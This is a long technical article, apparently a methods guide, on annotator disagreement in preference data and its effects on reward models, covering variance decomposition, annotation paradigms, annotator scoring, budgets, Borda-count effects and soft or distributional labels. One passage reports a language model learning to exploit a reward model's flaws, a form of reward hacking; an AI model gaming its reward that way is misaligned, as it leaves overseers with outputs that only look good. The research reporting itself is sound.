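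Features that don't depend on the labels predict much less. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) found that words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change what a sentence implies, explained about 3–5% of the variation in disagreement across 3,113 ChaosNLI items. In VariErr, the share of errors did not detectably differ between items with and without such words.

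Chew and colleagues also report a variance of 0.05 for passing noise. They calculated it without repeated labels, by scoring each label under two rules that give different results exactly when the annotator later rejected their own reason. The 0.05 therefore reflects a difference between scoring rules, not an annotator's lapses from one day to the next.

They then changed the standard and counted an answer as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The item variance fell to almost zero and the annotator variance rose to 1.41. Ambiguity was now associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.68, 95% range 0.50 to 0.92). Chew and colleagues suggest that annotators found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

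The definition of ambiguity could also make ambiguous items show fewer errors, even if nothing about the items affected whether people changed their minds. Suppose three annotators choose neutral and one chooses contradiction, which nobody else accepts. If the dissenter stands by contradiction, two labels have approval, so the item is ambiguous and contains no self-reported error. If the dissenter withdraws it, only neutral has approval, so the item is unambiguous and contains one error.

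### Who approves whose answers

The most informative analysis uses 7,710 judgements from the second round to model whether a judge approved an answer. It includes separate effects for the item, the judge, the annotator who gave the answer (the labeler) and each pairing of labeler and judge.

| Source | Variance | Share of total | Median odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 0.94 | 17% | 2.5 |
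| Judges | 1.16 | 21% | 2.8 |
| Labelers | 0.02 | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Labeler–judge pairings | 0.23 | 4% | 1.6 |
| Residual | 3.29 | 58% | |

Chew and colleagues report the four variances, and the other figures follow from formulas in Adam, Twabi and Manda (2021), *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures*. The residual in a logistic model is π²/3, or 3.29, whatever the data, so its 58% share does not measure noise. Adam and colleagues also warn that such shares are hard to interpret for yes-or-no outcomes. Items account for 40% of the remaining variance, judges for 49%, labelers for 1% and pairings for 10%.

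The median odds ratio, exp(0.95 × √variance), is easier to interpret. If two randomly chosen judges see the same answer from the same labeler, the more lenient one typically has 2.8 times the odds of approving it.

### Whether the data favour individual truths

According to Chew and colleagues, items should vary far more than judges, labelers or pairings if there is one shared truth, while labelers and pairings should vary far more than items if each annotator has their own truth. The results match neither pattern. The item variance is four times the pairing variance and nearly 50 times the labeler variance, but the judge variance is larger than the item variance.

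The argument for individual truths therefore depends heavily on the judge variance, which measures how much people differ in how readily they approve answers in general. On an item about a picture hitting a man on the head, one annotator rejected all five answers, including their own. As in the study of racist comments, a strict judge and a lenient one may still agree about which answers are better.

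Strictness probably also explains the annotator variance of 1.41 in the self-judgement analysis. Annotators there judge their own answers, so one who rejects many of them may have answered poorly or may be a strict judge. The pairwise analysis separates these two explanations, and it shows almost no difference between labelers and a large one between judges.

The pairing variance is better evidence, since it shows that some annotators approve each other's answers more than their general strictness would predict. But four of the 16 pairings pair an annotator with their own answers. If annotators had two to three times the odds of approving an answer because it was theirs, that alone could produce a variance of about 0.23, even if no two annotators thought alike. VariErr's totals are consistent with a preference of this size. Annotators approved 89% of their own answers, while at least two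 of the three other annotators approved 83% of answers. If those three judged independently, each would have approved about 74%. Their judgements were surely correlated, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

The model has no term for how a particular judge reads a particular item, so none of this shows that individual readings are rare. The two-against-two split over "savor" would end up mostly in the residual. A pairing term can detect two people who side with each other across the whole dataset, but not people who side with different judges on different items.

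The small number of annotators is another problem. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated measurements of plants on two to eight mountains and found that the estimated variance between mountains was biased and imprecise when there were fewer than five. The estimate was often zero, which could also have happened with VariErr's labeler variance. Even if Chew and colleagues knew the strictness of their four judges exactly, the 95% range for the variance among annotators in general would be about 0.4 to 16, so their data can't show whether judges or items matter more.

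The choice of items probably biases the result against finding a shared truth. ChaosNLI contains only items on which just three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Leaving out the easy items makes the remaining ones more alike, so the item variance would probably be larger in an ordinary dataset.

Chew and colleagues give several of these warnings themselves. They note that a design with few annotators can mix up the sources of disagreement, and that they studied only one task. They add that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, had the same training or share an expertise that others lack. They call their diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation.

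The second-round answers are more convincing evidence than the variances. Annotators withdrew some of their answers and stood by conflicting ones in other cases, so VariErr contains both mistakes and different readings. The variance shares don't show which is more common.

### Measuring personal readings directly

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, used a design that avoids most of these problems. About 30 people rated each characteristic, such as age or trustworthiness, for 84 voices or 84 faces, and rated each one twice. The researchers counted only a person's settled view of a particular voice or face as taste, not a general tendency to rate high or low, which might only reflect how the person used the scale.

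When people judged speakers' gender, age and health from their voices, shared impressions mattered more than personal ones. The two contributed about equally to judgments of attractiveness, trustworthiness and three other traits. An AI developer could use the same design to find out whether ratings of "helpful" depend more on shared impressions, as with age, or about equally on both, as with attractiveness.

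### When to use this method

Variance decomposition is a good first step for finding where disagreement comes from. It runs on standard statistical software, doesn't require guessing the number of preference groups, and works when tastes form a continuous range. But it can't identify preference groups or predict what each would answer, and a large item variance doesn't show which items are hard and which are subjective. For questions about particular items or groups, a latent preference model such as SDR is better if there are enough annotators to fit one.

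With preference pairs, the meaning of the annotator variance depends on the outcome the project chooses. If the outcome is agreement with the consensus, the variance mixes low ability with unusual taste. If it is picking the response on the left, the variance measures differences in position habits. If it is picking the longer response, the variance measures differences in preference for length. For example, if the average preference is zero and the annotator variance is 1 on the log-odds scale, an annotator one standard deviation above average picks the longer response 73% of the time, and one who is one standard deviation below picks it 27% of the time. The project still needs some pairs in which the longer response has a known error, to tell a preference for length from mistakes.

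### What a small project can fit

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) show in *Two Emojis of Difference* how little three annotators can establish. The annotators rated how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. Differences in how high the annotators scored overall accounted for 29.1% of the variance in the random effects, their reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, and differences between sentences for only 7.3%.

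A conventional test found significant differences within 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three annotators as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. The annotators disagreed about which models were better, and such disagreement averages out only with more annotators. Three annotators could not give a reliable ranking however many sentences they labeled, and a reliable ranking from 290 sentences would take 27 annotators.

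A project with three or four annotators should therefore use a fixed effect for each annotator and random effects only for items. It can then describe how those annotators differ, but not how people in general do. Oberpriller and colleagues instead recommend starting with random effects whatever the number of groups, and switching to fixed effects only if a variance is estimated as zero. Their advice is for studies in which the variance between groups is a side issue, such as a study of how temperature affects plant height. Here the variance between annotators is the result, so a project needs more annotators to estimate it.

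With ten annotators, a project could have everyone label the same 200 preference pairs and label 50 of them again some weeks later, for 2,500 labels in total. It could then fit this model:

log-odds of picking the longer response = average + item's shift + annotator's shift + shift for this annotator on this item

The annotator's shift measures a general leaning towards long or short responses. The last shift measures an annotator's settled view of a particular pair, which the model can separate from passing noise because 50 pairs are repeated. The estimates would still be rough. Even if each annotator's leaning were known exactly, the 95% range for the annotator variance would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it. A project that can collect more labels should add annotators before adding items.

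## Deciding what to do with contested items and outlying annotators

Even when a team knows why annotators disagreed, the right response depends on whether it wanted them to give their own views or apply a rule. Teams need to decide which they want before collecting labels, because that choice determines the instructions.

### Asking for opinions or for a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the two options descriptive and prescriptive. Annotators in a descriptive project give their own views, while those in a prescriptive project are asked to apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

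Descriptive labels show which items divide people and how acceptable a response would be to different users. But the annotators have to represent some population, which can take dozens or hundreds of people per item. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because there is no standard to check it against.

Prescriptive labels suit a developer who needs one consistent behaviour, such as a social media company with a content policy. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix either. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But guidelines never cover every case, and whoever writes them decides whose view counts.

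Röttger and colleagues think the worst choice is to make no decision. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three equal groups, and every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
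| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last group is the most relevant to preference data. Its members were supposed to apply a standard, but they disagreed as much as the people who gave their personal feelings, and on much the same posts. Annotators who are told to pick the "more helpful" response, with a one-line definition of helpful, are probably also giving their own opinions, even if the people running the project think they are applying a standard.

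The experiment shows that detailed guidelines make people agree, but not that the guidelines are good. Annotators told to label every post containing a certain word as hateful would reach a kappa near 1, even if many of those labels were wrong.

Annotators can also agree on labels without following the guidelines. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 12 guidelines for judging whether news sentences were subjective. One pair chose the labels directly. The other pair only picked which guidelines applied, and the researchers converted their choices into labels. Agreement on labels (Krippendorff's alpha) in two batches was 0.54 and 0.62 for the first pair and not much lower for the second, at 0.46 and 0.58. But the second pair's agreement on which guidelines applied was only 0.29 and 0.39, so they often reached the same label for different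 reasons. The first pair said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on.

Annotators took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences to pick guidelines, compared with 60 to pick labels. The comparison is rough, with two people per method, but a prescriptive project could reasonably ask annotators to pick guidelines for a small sample of items to check that they are still using the rules.

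Good guidelines usually take several rounds, and discussion doesn't settle every disagreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments that leave something unstated, alpha rose from 0.018 in the first set of items to 0.454 in the third as the team refined its guidelines. For *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers judged whether adjectives in biomedical research were promotional. They resolved most of their disagreements by talking, but could not settle "emerging" and "latest" with their guidelines.

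The case for written rules is stronger if a language model will later do the labelling. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that human annotators can ask what an instruction means, whereas a model in an ordinary labelling run has only the written instruction.

A project that trains a reward model can use different approaches for different questions. It can ask annotators to apply a rule to decide whether each response contains an error, then ask which response they personally prefer. It should be clear whether each question calls for applying a rule or stating a preference.

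### Rules for contested items

The rules below are for projects meant to collect annotators' own views. A project meant to have annotators apply one labeling rule should instead handle subjective items by making that rule more specific.

| Likely cause | Action | Reason | Sign that it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty | Show annotators the evidence, or let experts decide | More votes from the same people may repeat the same mistake | Experts working separately also split, or annotators understand the evidence and keep their labels |
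| Subjectivity | Add annotators and keep the share of votes for each response | The split is what the project wants to measure | Annotators change their labels on a repeat, or after someone points out an error |
| No settled preference | Record a tie or ask a clearer question | A forced choice adds noise | The same people pick the same response again with the positions swapped |
| Unclear instructions or prompt | Clarify the instructions, and record how each annotator read the prompt | People are answering different questions | People who read it the same way still split |
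| Carelessness | Remove the careless labels and replace them | They say nothing about the item | The annotator does well on easy items with known answers |

Experts should label difficult items separately before they discuss them. If they talk first, no one can tell whether they would have agreed on their own, and disagreement between experts is the best sign that an item is a matter of taste or standards.

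For subjective items, three labels are too few to estimate how opinion divides. If 60% of people prefer one response, the share in a sample of three has a standard error of 28 percentage points. With ten labels it is 15 points, and with 25 it is 10. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, cite earlier work in which more than ten labels per item were enough to capture the distribution of answers. They then simulated comparisons between two AI models, using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. When they scored each model on how well it matched the distribution of ratings, the smallest total that let them detect the difference was 1,000 labels, and detection worked best with 100 labels on each of ten conversations.

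Not every project should collect more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents. Labeling more items is better for estimating an average over many items, such as how often people prefer short responses, while collecting more labels per item is better for learning how people divide on particular items.

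Ties are worth keeping. Xu and colleagues argue that when several annotators choose "tie", they agree that neither response is better, so the item shouldn't count as contested.

Real users send unclear prompts, and Khurana and colleagues argue that a model should recognise when an input has several readings and when it has one reading but allows several valid opinions. Deleting the unclear prompts would remove the examples that could teach it to do so. A project could instead add a response that asks the user what they meant, and see whether annotators prefer it.

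Careless labels aren't always a reason to remove an annotator. In the enthymeme project, one kind of mistake was most common towards the end of each set of items, which the researchers attributed to overload. Replacing the late labels and shortening the sets would address that. Chew and colleagues also suggest breaks, random item order and monitoring response times. They treat such lapses as noise even when the right answer can differ between annotators.

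### Scoring annotators fairly

Judging annotators by their agreement with the consensus penalises those with unpopular tastes, so a project needs other ways to find bad annotators. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used several checks in a study where annotators rated how similar two responses were. Some pairs were identical, so the right rating was known, and some appeared twice in reversed order to test whether annotators rated them consistently. Agreement between annotators was fairly low for overall similarity (alpha 0.37) and higher for similarity of form (0.61), but individual annotators were highly consistent with themselves. They would have looked much worse if judged only by their agreement on overall similarity.

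Easy, checkable items are the best basis for removing someone. Suppose each annotator gets 20 preference pairs in which one response has an obvious error, and the project removes anyone who gets fewer than 15 right. About 2% of people who click at random would pass, and someone who is right 95% of the time would fail about once in 3,000 attempts. But if the items are so hard that a conscientious annotator is right only 80% of the time, that person would fail about 20% of the time, and the project would be removing people for lack of expertise. Annotators can also learn to recognise the test items or share the answers, so a project should replace the items regularly and make them look like the rest.

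*Self-agreement* is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that it is especially valuable where annotators are expected to disagree, as with favourite ice cream flavours. But it is harder to use than it sounds. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 annotators label 200 items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, then label them again two weeks later. Self-agreement averaged 74%, ranging from 67.5% to 81.5% across annotators.

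Much of that range is due to chance. With 200 repeated items, sampling error alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, and the observed standard deviation was 4.3. Roughly half of the variance between these annotators was therefore noise, even with far more repeats than most projects collect. With 20 repeats, the sampling error would be about 10 points. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who clicks at random on clear items, but not to rank ordinary annotators.

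Abercrombie and colleagues also tested the theory that annotators agree with themselves more on subjective items than on ambiguous or difficult ones. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relationship with the annotators' self-agreement rates. The researchers barely agreed with each other on two of the four tasks, so the labels may be unreliable, the theory may be wrong, or both.

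Some tools score annotators on both self-agreement and agreement with others. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes one that lets the user set the weight on each. In the earlier example of ten annotators, everyone has a self-agreement of 82%. If that counted equally with their average agreement with the other nine, the group of six would score about 75% and the group of four about 71%, though all ten are equally able. On subjective items, agreement with others should get no weight or be measured only among people with similar tastes.

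Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a model that assumes each group of annotators has its own right answer to each item, and that an annotator either gives that answer or labels without regard to it. In a simulation with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels per item, the model's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one right answer for everybody.

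Recovering a small group's answers takes more labels per item. In a further simulation, the model recovered the minority's answers with 92% accuracy from five labels per item when the minority was 30% of annotators, but the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 when it was 10%. Five randomly chosen annotators include nobody from a 10% minority 59% of the time, so it is cheaper to assign members of small groups deliberately than to buy more labels at random.

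NUTMEG also needs each annotator's group as an input. In their test on real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by age, race, gender and education. Models trained on the resulting labels predicted groups' ratings of politeness better than models trained on other labels, but the difference for offensiveness was not significant. *Who and What?* (2026) found that variation in labels seemed to come largely from how individuals reacted to certain items, more than from annotators' characteristics alone, so demographic groups may not help much. Groups based on annotators' answers may work better, but Ivey and colleagues have not tested that. If the project used such groups, it would have to score annotators on items it hadn't used to form the groups.

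### Careless annotators who agree with each other

A group score can be misleading when annotators share a shortcut. Suppose careful annotators never make mistakes, and the project randomises the position of the responses for each annotator and swaps them when it repeats a pair. Suppose also that the longer response contains the error in half of the checkable pairs.

| Annotator | Correct on easy checkable pairs | Self-agreement | Agreement with similar annotators |
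| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, with a minority taste | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Careful, with a taste nobody shares | 100% | 100% | No similar annotators |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the left response | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response without reading | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Annotators who pick the longer response without reading would look like a group with a perfectly consistent shared preference. The project can detect them only through the checkable pairs, and only because it balanced length across correct and incorrect responses. If the correct response were always the longer one, these annotators would get every checkable pair right.

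A latent preference model would have the same problem, since it would probably classify these people as a group that strongly prefers longer responses. Before accepting any preference group, a project should therefore check how the group's members do on easy items where their apparent preference would lead them to the wrong answer.

Annotators who paste every pair into the same chatbot are harder to catch because they would probably do well on all three scores. The project needs other evidence to identify them, such as response times or written reasons.

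The table also suggests that failing the easy checkable items is grounds for removing an annotator, especially if their self-agreement is also low. Disagreeing with everybody is a good reason to ask an annotator how they are reading the task, but not to remove them. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator's chance-corrected agreement with two returning colleagues was only 0.08 and 0.11. The team discussed its disagreements in several rounds, then revised the guidelines.

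### When only one label is possible

Some uses require one label per item, even when preference groups give different answers. Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the largest group's answer because most of their tasks were simple and they expected the supplied answers to reflect mainstream opinion. They also suggest using the most able group's answer, but they didn't compare the two options.

The better choice depends on why the groups disagree. Suppose 70 novices each have a 40% chance of picking the sound proof and 30 mathematicians each have a 90% chance. A majority vote among the novices would be right less than 5% of the time, while one among the mathematicians would almost always be right. In this case, the project should clearly follow the more able group.

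On the kettle pair, following the more able group makes little sense. Suppose the 40 people who like long responses get 92% of checkable items right and the 60 who like short ones get 90%. Being slightly better at spotting errors doesn't make someone's taste in length more important. The gap may also be due to chance, because with 20 checkable items per person its standard error is at least 1.3 points. If the developer has to pick one length for everybody, the larger group's answer will at least suit more people.

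An item can be both hard and subjective. For example, annotators may have to choose the best of four summaries, two of which get a figure wrong. The project can use its most able annotators to rule out the wrong answers, then choose the remaining answer that the largest group of annotators prefers.

The developer should also store the other groups' answers. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but records the dissenting opinions. If the developer later wants to serve different users differently, it won't have to collect the labels again.

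### An illustrative budget

The following numbers are invented. A project collected three labels for each of 1,000 preference pairs in a first round that cost $6,000, at $2 per label. Annotators disagreed on 300 pairs, and the project closely examined a random 60 of them, using repeats, a tie option and an expert check. It attributed the disagreement to taste in 30 pairs, difficulty in 18 and the lack of a settled preference in 12.

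| Cause | Share of the 60 | 95% range | Estimate for all 300 | Range for all 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taste | 50% | 37–63% | 150 | 112–188 |
| Difficulty | 30% | 18–42% | 90 | 55–125 |
| No settled preference | 20% | 10–30% | 60 | 30–90 |

These ranges account only for random variation from sampling 60 pairs. They don't account for mistakes in the diagnosis, which could matter more, since Xu and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably separate errors from legitimate variation.

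Some of the 700 uncontested pairs are unreliable too. If every taste pair divides people 60 to 40, three annotators will agree by chance on 28% of them, so there would be about 58 taste pairs that look unanimous in addition to the 150 contested ones. If annotators have a 40% chance of being right on each hard pair, there would be about 27 hard pairs on which all three chose the wrong response, in addition to the 90 contested ones.

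The project knows roughly how many of the other 240 contested pairs have each cause, but not which ones. Suppose an expert check costs $20 per pair. The next round could look like this:

| Step | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts check the other 240 contested pairs for errors | 240 checks | $4,800 |
| The original annotators see the 168 pairs without errors again, with a tie option | 504 labels | $1,008 |
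| Seven more annotators label each of the 150 taste pairs | 1,050 labels | $2,100 |
| Experts check 50 uncontested pairs | 50 checks | $1,000 |
| Total | | $8,908 |

The expert checks come before the repeats because pairs on which people are guessing look much like pairs on which they have no preference. The repeats will still misclassify some pairs, because even if all three annotators choose at random each time, at least two of them will repeat their earlier answer on about half the pairs. The ties they record are therefore more useful evidence than whether they repeat their answers.

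Uncertainty about the share due to taste makes little difference to the total cost. The total is about $8,400 if the true share is 37% and about $9,500 if it is 63%, assuming the other two causes stay in the same proportion to each other. So examining more pairs just to narrow the estimate would not be worth much.

Expert checks make up about two thirds of the bill, so the best way to save money is to use fewer of them. Suppose half of the contested pairs have technical prompts, and all 18 difficult pairs in the sample were among the 30 technical ones. Sending only technical pairs to experts would save $2,400. But even with no errors found in the sample's 30 non-technical pairs, the true error rate for such pairs could be as high as about 10%, so up to about 12 of the 120 unchecked pairs could contain errors.

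The project could also spend the $8,908 on about 1,480 new pairs with three labels each. That is probably the better choice if the project mainly needs a wider range of prompts, but a poor one if many of the contested pairs are technical, because the new pairs would contain the same kinds of errors and the same annotators would miss them.

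## What reward models learn from contested labels, and how to train them better

Finding out why annotators disagreed takes extra labels and expert time, so a team needs to know how skipping this step affects the trained model. A Bradley–Terry model learns a score gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.41, from any 60–40 split. That is much too small for the proof pair, where the gap should be about 3.9 if careful experts would pick the sound proof 98% of the time. If the reward model has also learned from other pairs to add 0.5 for a polished layout, it will score a polished proof with a hidden error above a plain, correct one.

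A score gap of 0.41 matches the vote on the kettle pair, but the next training step can exaggerate the majority's preference. According to a standard result that Shirali and colleagues use, ideal training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(score gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model is equally likely to write either kettle response, the trained model writes the short one 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, the 40% of people who wanted a long response almost never get one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO increasingly favoured the majority's choices, while its score gaps for the minority's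 choices were negative and kept falling.

Taking a majority vote before training widens the gap further. On pairs that divide people 60–40, the majority of three annotators favours the more popular response 65% of the time, so a model trained on many such pairs learns an average gap of 0.61. With five annotators per pair, it learns 0.77.

### Why pooled votes produce a Borda count

When a prompt has more than two responses, pooling can also rank them in an order few people would expect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

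Suppose a third response to the kettle question is eight paragraphs long. Sixty people like short responses. The other 40 like three paragraphs best but prefer eight paragraphs to three sentences. The satisfaction scores below are out of 10, and everyone picks the response that satisfies them more.

| Response | Satisfaction of the 60 | Satisfaction of the 40 | Average satisfaction | Average win rate |
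| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three sentences | 10 | 6 | 8.4 | 60% |
| Three paragraphs | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 70% |
| Eight paragraphs | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 20% |

The three-sentence response gives the highest average satisfaction and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But the three-paragraph response has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to the eight-paragraph one. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for three sentences, 0.31 for three paragraphs and −1.24 for eight. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose three paragraphs over three sentences, but only 40% do.

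This happens because each response has only one score to account for all its comparisons. Training stops adjusting that score when the response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A response with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the order of the actual win rates. How much people like a response affects its score only if it changes which response they pick.

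The ranking also depends on which responses the project collected. Without the eight-paragraph response, the three-sentence response would rank first. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally common types of people, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, however many labels the project collects. They found a similar problem in survey answers from 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. An answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group ranked first by Borda count, but it lost first place after a modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons.

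Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 people who like short responses pretended to prefer eight paragraphs to three, the three-paragraph response would win only 40% of its comparisons, and their favourite would come first.

Pooling does less harm when annotators make random mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise affects every response in the same way, the scores still rank responses by average satisfaction. Random clicking shrinks the gaps between the scores but keeps their order. A hidden error can change their order because it makes only one response look better than it is.

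Some votes don't fit any set of scores. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, the best-fitting scores rate all three equally and predict 50% for every pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed representation of the text helps the reward model tell responses apart but also exposes more of these circular preferences. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

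### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models detect when people disagree. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref.

For a reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the gap between its scores for the two responses averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.22 when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models score contested pairs much like agreed ones. But 1.22 is about halfway between the averages for agreed winners and ties, so disagreement did narrow this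 model's gap a little, though less when the opposing preferences were strong.

Zhang and colleagues then used small score gaps to predict which pairs were strongly contested. They measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The models they trained scored 0.44 to 0.49, and the two public models scored 0.49 and 0.40. If the test sets contained the usual share of strongly contested pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so most of these results are indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.40 probably reflects a real tendency for contested pairs to have larger score gaps. This may be because responses that divide people strongly differ in ways the model has learned to reward, such as length.

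### AI judges on contested pairs

Developers often use a language model instead of people to compare responses. Zhang and colleagues gave such a model the same kinds of pairs and counted how often it chose a winner rather than a tie.

| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
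| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was less decisive about contested pairs overall, but no less decisive about strongly contested pairs than about agreed ones.

A judge that names a winner isn't necessarily wrong, because it may be predicting the majority's choice, but a benchmark causes problems when it treats a minority choice as a failure. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured complying 68% of the time and refusing 18%. Zhang and colleagues also used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Eight of these prompts were unclear, and on six of the eight, one of the models asked the user what they meant. The model that asked lost five of those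 six comparisons, so tuning a model to do well on this benchmark would train it not to ask for clarification.

A project can also choose the wrong judge by comparing candidates with ratings from people who had to pick a single answer. Suppose 100 responses must be rated acceptable or unacceptable. Either rating is defensible for 50 of them, but people who have to choose usually pick "acceptable". One judge also picks "acceptable" for those 50 but makes ten mistakes on the rest. A second judge picks "unacceptable" for those 50 and makes no mistakes on the rest. The first judge matches the human ratings 90% of the time and the second only 50%, even though the second never gave an indefensible rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that judges selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than judges selected by a method that allows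 for several correct ratings. The way people were asked for ratings was an important part of the problem, so a project should let them mark every rating they consider defensible.

### Soft labels

The simplest remedy is to train on the share of votes, known as a *soft label*, instead of a single winner. For a 60–40 split, the loss becomes:

loss = −0.6 × log P(A over B) − 0.4 × log P(B over A)

Training on each annotator's vote separately has the same effect if every pair has the same number of votes. This keeps the gap at 0.41 instead of inflating it.

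Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared reward models trained on soft labels with ones trained on majority labels. When trained on MultiPref, the majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but the soft-label model was more accurate on the PPE-P benchmark (59.3% against 57.1%). When trained on HelpSteer3, the soft-label model was slightly better on both. The soft-label models' probabilities were also generally closer to the actual outcomes. When Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model, the majority-label one soon led to worse responses, because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. They measured response quality with another reward model, so this is only indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

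Soft labels don't show why people disagreed. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote were no better at detecting contested pairs than those trained on the majority's label. But once a project knows why annotators disagreed, soft labels are a convenient way to use that knowledge. After an expert check, the project can set the label for the sound proof to 0.98 and leave the label for the short kettle response at 0.6. If annotators find two greetings equally good, a label of 0.5 will train the reward model to give them similar scores.

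### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also predict two numbers for each response, a mean score and a variance that represents how much people's scores differ. In the version proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the chance that someone prefers A to B is:

P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ is the same S-shaped function as in the earlier models of annotators, and a 60% vote means the fraction in brackets is 0.25. The means could differ by 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or by 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, so simple choices between A and B alone can't determine the spread.

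Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using the strength of each preference. In their model, a score difference below 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and above 1.5 is a significant one.

| Spread of the score difference | Ties | Slight preferences | Significant preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

In both rows, people choose each response equally often, but the model can now distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from one that divides people.

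This model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as an ordinary one, at 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. Its AUROC for detecting strongly contested pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The original method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, reached 0.55 and 0.57 and predicted choices much less accurately. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2, 0.65, but its accuracy at predicting choices was about two percentage points below that of the best models.

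An AUROC of 0.65 is better than guessing but still low. If 15% of pairs are strongly contested and the project flags the 15% that look most contested, only about 27% of the flagged pairs will be strongly contested, assuming the model's scores follow bell curves. That is accurate enough to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but not to decide which to delete.

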